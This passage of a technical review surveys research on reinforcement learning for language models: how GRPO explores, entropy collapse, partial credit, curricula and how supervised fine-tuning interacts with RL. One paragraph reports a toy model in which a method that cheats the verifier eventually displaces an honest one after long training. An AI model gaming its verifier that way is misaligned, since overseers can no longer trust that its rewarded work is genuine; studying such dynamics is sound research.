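One experiment replaced the initial period of partial credit with practice on other families of puzzles. The target puzzles required a machine to accept tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Practice on another kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, but practice on puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not, although the two families were about equally difficult. Defining the edge of competence by success rate alone would miss this difference, because the preparatory problems must also involve the ideas that the target puzzles require.

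Partial credit also has limits. On PREPEND, a harder family of problems, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program ever passed all the tests.

Sun's group also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on problems with separate features, such as a moving box or gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. The researchers think composition was easier here than in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. When a problem required a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path, the success rate stayed near zero.

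### Where the studies agree and how far they apply

In all of these experiments, RL depends on what the model already has, whether it builds long solutions from known operations, connects known functions, or chooses between known methods. None of them shows RL producing a basic operation that the starting model had no means of producing. But in several, RL reaches whole solutions that ordinary sampling would almost never find, especially when the training problems are slightly beyond what the model can do reliably. On problems that earlier training covers well, the gains are mostly in pass@1.

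The experiments with the most control over training history used very small models. Zhang's group used models with 100 million parameters. The chess models had at most 1 billion, and the RL runs used to fit the formula only went up to 680 million. Larger models might need fewer examples of a new setting or benefit from a different split of compute. Shen and colleagues warn against using their percentages as predictions for language models.

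The tasks are also narrow. The chess vocabulary has 81 tokens and the word-problem vocabulary has 2,200, while a general language model needs around 100,000 tokens and factual knowledge about the world. Harder word problems require more operations of the same kind. A hard mathematics problem may be short but depend on one unfamiliar idea, and the bouncing-ball experiment suggests that RL does much worse on such problems.

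Mid-training is the least realistic part of these experiments. The chess pipeline has no separate mid-training stage, and the word-problem pipeline uses more examples from the same generator, chosen to match the RL problems. Mid-training for full-size models also adds new knowledge, new formats and reasoning traces from stronger models, as with Llama in *OctoThinker*. The equal-compute comparison therefore compares the value of seeing solutions with that of practising the same kind of problem. It doesn't measure the benefit of adding material the model has never seen.

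## How does reinforcement learning explore, and where does it stop?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, exploration is mostly sampling. The model writes several attempts at a problem, which differ by chance, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The algorithm has no separate mechanism for finding untried approaches, so what the model can discover depends on the attempts it happens to write, and therefore on the probabilities it starts with.

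### When a group of attempts teaches anything

GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another, so it learns from a group only if some succeed and some fail. Suppose each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$. All succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate $p$ | Mixed group, $G=16$ | Mixed group, $G=512$ |
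|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.40 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00016 | 0.005 |

With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 0.001, the model gets a group with both successes and failures about once in 63 visits to the problem. At a success rate of $10^{-5}$, 100 visits would produce no successes 98% of the time. Until the first success, the problem contributes nothing to training, and its success rate can rise only if training on other problems helps. Groups of 512, the size used in *BroRL*, reach success rates about 32 times lower but require 32 times as many rollouts per visit.

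*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that training on hard problems helped most with those the model already solved some of the time. The starting model solved only 24% of the hard training problems in 64 attempts, and a group of 16 attempts usually contained no success. Problems that the model had solved one to six times in eight gained 16 to 18 percentage points by the next time they came up in training, while those it had solved less or more often gained 5 points or less. Repeated training on 60 hard problems that the model had solved at least once in 32 attempts raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but did not improve its results on the other 293 hard problems or a held-out set. Practice on one hard problem apparently did little to help with others, though a small benefit would be difficult to detect on problems the model solved so rarely.

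If the base model limits what training can improve, separate training runs from the same base model should improve on the same problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that they do, and that these problems differ between base models.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) splits the 30 problems of AIME 2025 into three groups by how difficult they were for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model. The model initially solved the easiest group 22.7% of the time, and it improved drastically on that group during reinforcement learning. Of the problems it had failed in all 32 initial attempts, it still failed most in all 32 attempts at the end of training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, in which those who have much receive more.

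### Why one good solution crowds out another

Sampling also favours some correct solutions over others. The research group Geodesic illustrated this in 2026 with a toy model on the forum LessWrong. The model chooses among a few options, and option $i$ has probability $\pi_i \propto e^{\theta_i}$, where $\theta_i$ is an adjustable score. The average update is

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \pi_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

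where $R_i$ is the option's reward and $\bar{R}$ the current average reward. The bracket is the advantage. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because the model can learn about an option only when it tries it.

Take two correct solutions, A and B, each with reward 1. Their advantages are always equal, but if A is likelier it gets the larger update, which makes it likelier still. The ratio between them changes at the rate

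$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} \propto (\pi_A-\pi_B)(1-\bar{R})$$

This stays positive as long as A is ahead and some attempts still fail. If A starts at 2%, B at 1% and wrong answers at 97%, solving the equations gives the following course.

| Overall success rate | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (start) | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| 50% | 43% | 7% | 6 |
| 90% | 85% | 5% | 16 |
| 99% | 97% | 2% | 50 |

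B gains probability at first, while both solutions take it from the wrong answers, but then loses probability to A. These results are averages over infinitely many samples. In practice, a solution with probability 0.02 is missing from 72% of groups of 16, and when A appears in such a group alongside failures, the update favours only A. Geodesic's simulations with small samples show that luck in the first few steps can decide which solution dominates, even when both start equally likely.

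A worse solution can also stay ahead for a long time if it starts out more likely. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest method works on 80% of tasks and a method that cheats the verifier works on all of them. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest method first and switches to cheating only after prolonged training. In this toy model, exact training always reaches the highest reward eventually, but a real run may end before then. Zhao's group saw something similar when a small model settled on a less accurate answer format that was more common at the start.

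Geodesic stresses that a three-option model proves nothing about language models, which share weights across many problems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common in actual runs.

### Falling entropy

As a few ways of answering take over, the model's attempts become more alike. Researchers track this with entropy, averaged over the positions in the text:

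$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\ln \pi(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.056. At zero the model writes the same answer every time, every group is all right or all wrong, and GRPO learns nothing more.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula links entropy to the benchmark score $R$:

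$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each position, so the score rises linearly as that number falls. With made-up values of $a=40$ and $b=85$, a model would score 12 at $H=0.6$ and 41 at $H=0.1$. Its score could never exceed $b-a=45$, which it would reach when entropy is zero.

Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to 11 models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Values of $a$ and $b$ estimated from the first 36 steps predicted results over the next 200 steps to within about one point. For a given model, $a$ and $b$ were nearly the same across three reinforcement learning algorithms, which suggests that the constants reflect the model and its data.

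Entropy falls when training makes likely tokens more likely, and it rises when training makes unlikely tokens more likely. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. The tokens the model favoured were usually the ones rewarded, so training made the model more confident in them.

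The formula describes runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up, and it doesn't establish that falling entropy causes the plateau. Entropy should also fall as a model learns which method works. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms on models with 3 and 7 billion weights and found that ranking the algorithms by entropy did not give the same order as ranking them by score. One method, GTPO, drove training entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-weight model scored 71.0% on MATH-500. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) linked the collapse in entropy to a different problem, poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

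High entropy is only useful if some of the variety leads to correct answers. Clip-Cov, one of two methods Cui's group proposed for preserving entropy, excludes a few of the tokens with the highest covariance from each update. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers ran to the length limit without stating a result. Nearly every rollout then failed, so training had almost no groups with both correct and incorrect answers, which it needed to recover.

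### Ways to keep exploring, and the help they need

The simplest remedies change only the update rule. Cui's other method, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Cui's group compared both methods with ordinary GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

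The larger model gained more, including 15 points on AIME 2024 with KL-Cov. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets a similar effect from GRPO's existing limits on how far a token's probability can move. The cap on increases lowers entropy because it holds back rare tokens more than common ones, while the cap on decreases raises it. Adjusting the two caps prevented collapse and improved pass@k. All of these methods slow the loss of variety, but none uses outside solutions, so the trained model still won't write a solution that the starting model never would.

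Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that the length of each attempt also matters. In their view, reinforcement learning merely sharpens the starting model when the attempts are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the problems are narrow and the reward is pass or fail. The easiest way to raise the reward under those conditions is to find one successful rollout and repeat it. Longer attempts give the model room to chain skills, for instance by proposing an answer, checking it, finding the error and trying again. The starting model may be very unlikely to produce a long chain even though it can already perform each step.

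Chaining guesses within one attempt makes the attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose a single guess is right with probability 0.001 and the model can reliably recognise a right answer. An attempt with room for 100 guesses then succeeds about 10% of the time, and the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures rises from 0.016 to 0.80. The search is no more efficient, because the group makes as many guesses as 1,600 separate short attempts would. But training now rewards the whole procedure of guessing and checking, which the model can use on other problems. In real reasoning, the model can also use earlier mistakes to improve later guesses.

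*e3* (2025), the paper behind this argument, tested it on the number puzzle Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A model trained with a short token budget kept making progress with 8 to 16 times that budget at test time. By comparison, a model without this gap between checking and solving improved by at most 2% with 16 times the budget. So the method needs no teacher during reinforcement learning, but the starting model must already be better at checking than at solving. In Gandhi's experiments, Llama needed examples of checking and backtracking before it could make similar progress.

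Another remedy is to make the reward more detailed. Setlur and Kumar looked at mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They report that the model rarely learned to solve these when trained with a pass-or-fail reward, but learned to solve many of them when rewarded for progress at intermediate steps. Sun and colleagues used partial credit in the same way on the Manufactoria puzzles. They add that a model may need hundreds or thousands of training steps on a single hard problem, and that it gets less of this practice in a large mixed training set, where the problem seldom comes up.

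Developers could therefore train on hard problems only. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that this steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model could not solve, even though success on the training problems improved little. Prolonged training also made the model worse at easier problems, so pass@1 fell. Developers would need to keep easier problems in the training set to avoid this loss.

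*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supplies outside help where every rollout fails. Each round has three steps.

1. The researchers sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find out which ones the model solves seldom or never.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 of these, ten that the model barely reaches and ten just beyond its reach, and the model trains on them by SFT.
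3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and ones it sometimes solves.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models and 10.3 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models solved 226 test problems that they had not solved before, but failed on 38 that they had. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary reinforcement learning had a slightly higher pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks.

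The starting scores call for some caution. In these tests, a recent 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% with a single attempt in DeepSeek's own tests. A tight limit on answer length may explain the gap. If so, some of the "new" solutions may come from models that learned to finish sooner. The comparison also combines the teacher's solutions with a better choice of problems, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

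| Remedy | Outside help during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Changing clipping or protecting entropy | none |
| Longer attempts that chain skills | none, if the model can already check its work |
| Training only on hard problems | someone to select the problems |
| Partial credit | tests or a second model to score progress |
| Curriculum with teacher solutions | 20 worked solutions per round, 60 in all |

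Sixty solutions are far fewer than the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for distillation. They can be enough because the model needs only its first few successes from outside, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. However, even full solutions may not help the model with other problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, giving the model a teacher's derivations for some problems raised its success rate on those problems from 12% to 59% but did not help on neighbouring ones.

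### Could a model just imitate its own successes?

If exploration is only sampling and selection, a developer might skip reinforcement learning and instead collect the model's correct answers, fine-tune on them and repeat. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, claims that this works less well than reinforcement learning, and cites this as support for the signal-to-noise account of why reinforcement learning succeeds.

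The two methods are closer than their names suggest. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

When correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, failures contribute nothing to the gradient and each correct rollout has a weight of 1, as in SFT. A single RL update on fresh samples is therefore the same as an SFT update on the correct ones, apart from its size. GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward. In theory, subtracting an average that doesn't depend on the individual rollout reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Any lasting difference must come from the effects of small samples, reused data and limits on each update.

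Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. Their simplest method, RAFT, repeatedly samples four attempts at each problem and fine-tunes on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for slight changes in the model since it generated the samples. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
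|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.1% | 25.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |

Even plain RAFT achieved more than 80% of GRPO's gain on both models, and RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its entropy had dropped, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the cap on increases in token probability helped RAFT++ keep more entropy and improve further.

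Millidge is right that GRPO ends up ahead, but the gap on these tasks is too small to support strong theoretical conclusions. The gap can be much larger when the model has to combine skills. In an experiment by Yuan's group with invented string functions, imitating successes did far worse than reinforcement learning.

### What failures add

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its correct rollouts more likely, and another only to make its incorrect rollouts less likely. The first copy solved more problems than the starting model when given one attempt, but fewer when given more than eight. The second improved almost as much at one attempt as a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it matched or beat the starting model at 256 attempts. Its entropy stayed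 close to the starting model's.

Averaged over all possible samples, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones give the same training signal, because any probability taken from wrong answers must go to correct ones. With only a few samples at a time, however, errors build up differently. When training raises the probability of one correct answer, it lowers the probability of all others, including other correct ones, and the model becomes more likely to draw the same answer again. When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, that answer comes up less often, so the effect fades.

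Penalising a wrong answer shifts probability mainly to whatever the model already considered the next most plausible option. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe learning from failures as refining existing knowledge rather than introducing new behaviour. A second experiment, on Qwen3-4B, fits this description. The model can answer with or without extended thinking, and its thinking mode solves 94.5% of the MATH test at the first attempt. Starting from the mode without thinking, training on failures reached 94.0%, bringing out an ability the model already had, while training on successes brought no improvement.

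Xiong and colleagues found that training on failures can also do harm. In a basic algorithm that gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, leaving out problems where all the rollouts failed improved training more than any other change. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over that algorithm to the fact that it ignores these problems, and very little to its division by the spread of rewards. Yet Chen's group raised pass@256 by training only on such problems. The results are compatible because Xiong's group ran this test on a small Llama model and measured average reward, while Chen's used a Qwen model with strong mathematics training and measured success within 256 attempts. Pushing a model away from its wrong answers helps if the answers it shifts toward are likely to be better.

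### A task where rare demonstrations are enough

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) proves how the process works in a case simple enough to analyse. The task is parity, in which the model must find the product of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples are short and give only the answer, which is very hard to learn to produce in one step. Others are long and also include the running product after each number, which makes every step easy.

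Let $p$ now be the share of long examples. Next-token training teaches the model to imitate the mixture, so it writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a short guess that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampling is $(1+p)/2$, or 62.5% for $p=0.25$. But if it always picks the most probable next token, it does no better than chance whenever $p$ is below one third, because after the first token it stops with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$ and continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$. At $p=0.25$, stopping is more probable, so the model always stops there.

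Reinforcement learning then keeps the correct answers. All the long ones survive and half the short ones do, which doubles the odds of a long answer:

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

One round raises the share from 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold, and the model then solves the task every time. Starting from 0.01, it takes six rounds. In experiments with 50 numbers and $p=0.25$, transformers were still at chance after about ten million pretraining examples, then reached 100% accuracy after reinforcement learning on a tiny fraction of that number. Their answers grew longer as they improved, and the same process may help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training.

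The theorem holds only if the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small in $d$. A share of $1/d^2$ is large enough, which for 50 numbers means one demonstration in 2,500. A share of $2^{-d}$, about one in a quadrillion, is too small. The model must also have learned from the long demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. In a related experiment on seven-digit multiplication with 10% long demonstrations, the model had not learned from them in any of three runs, and the later reinforcement learning failed too.

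The proof covers a simplified model made of linear predictors, with a reward that checks each step. It uses STaR, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct outputs, so in this case reinforcement learning only has to imitate successes. By the definitions used so far, this is sharpening, because a quarter of sampled answers already contained the full method, although the ability would have seemed new to someone who looked only at the model's most probable answer.

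Tsilivis and colleagues saw a second phase in a real language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics, with full working in only 5% of the examples. During reinforcement learning, the model quickly matched one that had seen full working in every example. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining by then.

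### What AlphaZero had that language models lack

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and random play, without any human games, and became stronger than the best existing programs. It shows that reinforcement learning can discover a great deal without demonstrations, which is the natural objection to the claim that the starting model must supply the ability. Like the Atari programs, it needed an enormous amount of play to learn from scratch.

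Self-play also solved the problem of getting mixed groups, because every decisive game has a winner and a loser, even when both players are beginners. As AlphaZero improved, its opponent improved equally, which kept the difficulty right for learning. A mathematics problem has a fixed difficulty, so a model that fails it every time gets no easier version unless someone provides one. A curriculum is an attempt to set the right difficulty by hand, which AlphaZero didn't need because it played against itself.

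The rules of a board game also allow exact search. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, and AlphaZero could try out continuations before choosing a move. It then trained its network to predict the moves this search ranked highest, which gave it a detailed target at every move without a human teacher. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, for thousands of steps, and most partial solutions have no reliable score. According to Millidge, attempts to add components from older reinforcement learning systems to language models, such as networks that estimate the value of a partial solution or stores of past attempts, have done worse than plain GRPO-style training.

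Language models start from human text because random tokens practically never form a correct proof, whereas random play can at least finish a game. The chess models of Shen's group likewise started from human games. Formal mathematics is closer to AlphaZero's situation because a proof checker can judge every step exactly, but it still has no opponent to set problems of the right difficulty. Millidge thinks exploration in general is far from solved. He says developers now either collect human data on every valuable task or show models many examples of people exploring, hoping the models will learn to explore on their own.

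## Does fine-tuning on trajectories before reinforcement learning help or hinder it?

Most developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning (RL). This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can raise the success rate on hard problems, so that more groups of rollouts contain the mix of successes and failures that RL learns from. But SFT also teaches the model to write like its examples. A correct method that the examples never use may become too rare for RL to find, and the model may lose some of its variety before RL, which usually reduces variety further as entropy falls. SFT isn't strictly necessary, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without it.

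### Reinforcement learning before pretraining ends

A group at Harvard University compared the two routes at many stages of pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained several models on the same questions:

- RL alone, using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question
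- SFT on one solution per question
- SFT on all available solutions, about 23 per question
- each kind of SFT followed by RL

RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the usual rule-of-thumb amount for a model of this size, RL alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone beat SFT on one solution per question and matched SFT followed by RL.

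The results from the earliest checkpoints are fragile. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (February 2026), a blog post on the first version of the work, reports that the group ran RL with four random seeds on the early checkpoints and published the best result. Some runs did not improve at all. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward rose as it did in a successful run, but the reward on held-out questions stopped at 10%, which the model could earn through correct formatting alone. The 18% therefore shows what RL can achieve from such a checkpoint, but a developer who ran it once might get much less.

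On the harder MATH benchmark, RL alone improved every checkpoint by 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, pretrained on the same text scored higher but gained no more from RL. Pretraining the small model on another 10 billion tokens of mathematical text did close the gap with SFT. More than a billion of those tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model still learned to imitate worked solutions, even without a separate SFT stage.

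A developer could also try to make up for a weak starting model by sampling more rollouts per question during RL. Bansal and colleagues tested this on questions that a 1-billion-parameter model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. RL with 64 rollouts reached about the same accuracy as RL with 5 but used much more compute.

### Does SFT cause the sharpening?

In these experiments, RL after SFT raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32. When the group applied RL to the same checkpoint without SFT first, both rose. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening results largely from the SFT stage. They suggest that SFT has already trained the model on solutions to the questions used in RL, so RL can do little except refine them.

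This can't be the whole explanation, because the models Yue's group studied in mathematics went straight from pretraining to RL and still did worse than their starting models at large $k$. Qwen2.5's pretraining may have had the same effect as SFT if it included many worked solutions, but then the cause would be earlier exposure to solutions at any stage, not SFT in particular. Yue's curves also crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32.

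A higher pass@32 also doesn't show that a model has learned to solve new problems. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01 to 0.18, pass@32 on that problem rises from 28% to 99.8%, even though the model could already solve it. An undertrained checkpoint solves many problems only rarely, so sharpening alone, which makes solutions it can already produce more likely, would raise its pass@32.

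SFT had already raised pass@32 considerably, so the slight fall after it also started from a higher level. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL with and without SFT ended with about the same pass@32. The variety of the examples mattered more. SFT on all 23 solutions gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL with or without SFT, and adding RL to it gave the best pass@1.

Outside mathematics, SFT did lower the average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL alone left the scores almost unchanged. Part of this difference may come from the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for SFT than for RL. The SFT data also contained only mathematics, whereas developers of general models usually mix in other material, as DeepSeek did for R1.

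Bansal and colleagues then combined the two objectives. At each step they computed an RL update and an SFT update from the same weights $\theta$, using a separate optimiser for each, and applied the average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{RL}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Among the methods that used one solution per question, this method gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint, and it preserved general abilities. But its pass@1 was lower than that of RL alone or SFT alone, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it wins "across metrics" is too strong.

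### Counting different solutions

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) examined how many different solutions a model writes to the same problem. It compared four versions of public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights: the base model, one trained with RL, one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's trajectories, and one fine-tuned on those trajectories and then trained with RL. Each model wrote 256 answers to every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

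To decide whether two answers count as different, the researchers compared their wording with a score called chrF:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

$P$ is the share of short character sequences in the first answer that also occur in the second, and $R$ is the share of those in the second that also occur in the first. With $P = 0.7$ and $R = 0.6$, the score is 0.62. Swapping the answers gives 0.68, and the average of the two scores is 0.65. The researchers grouped answers with an average similarity of at least 0.6 and counted each group as one reasoning path.

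SFT increased the number of correct paths but left many incorrect ones. RL sharply reduced the number of incorrect paths, whether it started from the base model or the fine-tuned one, and usually reduced the number of correct paths too. The researchers think this explains why SFT usually comes before RL, since SFT adds new solutions and RL then removes the bad ones.

Some of these changes follow from accuracy alone. A model with five correct answers out of 256 can have at most five correct paths, so any method that makes a weak model more accurate can raise the number of correct paths. The drop in correct paths after RL is better evidence, because the number of correct answers rose at the same time. Paths are only clusters of similar wording, so DeepSeek-R1's long, wandering style may turn one mathematical idea into many paths.

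In a second analysis, Matsutani and colleagues sorted the sentences from all the models into 2,000 groups by meaning and ranked the groups by how often each model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made the decline about 2.5 times steeper, and SFT made it about a third as steep. If a base model's frequency halved every 300 ranks, for example, it would halve every 120 after RL and every 900 after SFT. After RL, models mostly used the same kinds of sentence as before, while SFT greatly changed the kinds they used.

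The two studies agree about RL after SFT but appear to disagree about RL on a base model.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Matsutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | small, with at most 60 billion tokens of pretraining | mostly Qwen2.5 models, already strong in mathematics |
| SFT data | solutions to the same questions used in RL | DeepSeek-R1's trajectories |
| Measure of variety | problems solved within 32 attempts | differently worded solutions to each problem |
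| RL on the base model | variety rises | variety usually falls |
| RL after SFT | variety falls slightly | variety usually falls |

The number of problems a model can solve and the number of correct paths it has can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has ten ways to solve one problem and none to solve another, and after RL it has one way to solve each. It now solves twice as many problems with a fifth as many paths. The starting model probably matters too. When Matsutani and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker in mathematics than Qwen, RL increased the number of correct paths, much as RL on early checkpoints raised pass@32 in the Harvard study. They did not match the training data between SFT and RL, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

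### How much backtracking the examples should contain

Whether SFT helps or harms should depend on the choice of examples. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied one feature of the examples, the number of times a solution goes down a wrong branch and returns. They generated the solutions with search programs, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on them and then ran RL.

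| Task | Accuracy before training | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after RL with no backtracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (finding the rule behind a row of coloured cells) | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. With only three tasks to compare, difficulty is hard to separate from the type of problem. Systematic search helps on Countdown and Sudoku, while Arc 1D depends on spotting a rule. But the amount of backtracking can matter a lot, since training on Sudoku broke down with one backtrack and again with ten. RL without SFT also failed on Sudoku, where its reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting.

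The group also tested whether the examples have to be correct. On Countdown, trajectories from Alibaba's QwQ-32B that ended in wrong answers prepared the model for RL almost as well as correct ones, which agrees with Gandhi's earlier result. But when they paired each question with the solution to a different question, accuracy after RL was 0% on all three tasks. SFT had taught the model to ignore the question, and RL could not undo it. This is the clearest case of SFT blocking later learning, although no developer would deliberately prepare data this way.

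Short examples without backtracking helped on other tasks. Cai and colleagues used RL to train a separate model on each of eight tasks, then fine-tuned fresh copies on the trained models' correct solutions and ran RL again. The new models did better than models trained with RL alone on all but Countdown and Sudoku. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the fresh copies had in effect benefited from two rounds of RL.

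### Whether a stronger model stays ahead

RL can narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker SFT model, which may make improving the SFT model less worthwhile. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and ran RL from two of the resulting models. The stronger one led by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 before RL on mathematics and by 1.6 points afterwards.

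The gap doesn't narrow on every test. NVIDIA had used the same RL recipe and data on DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model to make AceReason-Nemotron 1.0. Subtracting the published scores gives the stronger SFT model's lead over DeepSeek's model.

| Benchmark | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
| AIME 2025 | 9.4 points | 11.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 11.2 points | 5.4 points |
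| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9.7 points | 8.0 points |

The lead shrank on three benchmarks and grew on AIME 2025, where the stronger model rose from 48.4% to 64.8%. Better SFT therefore still helped after a long RL run. Liu and colleagues also found that adding new problems to the datasets helped more than adding more solutions to existing ones, though both helped.

Liu and colleagues also found that choosing the right sampling temperature during RL can limit the loss of variety. At a temperature of 0.6, the fine-tuned model's entropy started at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, and the model scored 52.4% on AIME 2025 after one stage of RL. At 0.85, its entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.38 and it scored 56.8%. At 1.0, it scored almost the same on AIME 2025 as at 0.85 but did worse on the other three tests. They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. Evidently, a model that has become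 too uniform after SFT can regain some useful variety without new examples.

They report that RL raised pass@k above the SFT model's even for large $k$, contrary to the pattern in the Harvard experiments. But Wu's group found that version 1.0 lost more solvable problems during RL than it gained.

### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

Running RL from every SFT checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to know in advance which one will do best. Shen and colleagues used pretraining loss to predict results after RL. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) looked for predictors in SFT checkpoints. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chess with different mixtures of data and then ran RL on four chess tasks.

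Three measurements taken before RL predicted the average score after it: the checkpoint's average score, the share of moves in its reasoning that were legal, and another model's rating of that reasoning. A score on a single task could be misleading. In the task below, the model has to pick the best of five moves.

| SFT data | Correct before RL | Legal moves in reasoning before RL | Correct after RL |
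|---|---|---|---|
| successful answers from Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 35% | 34% |
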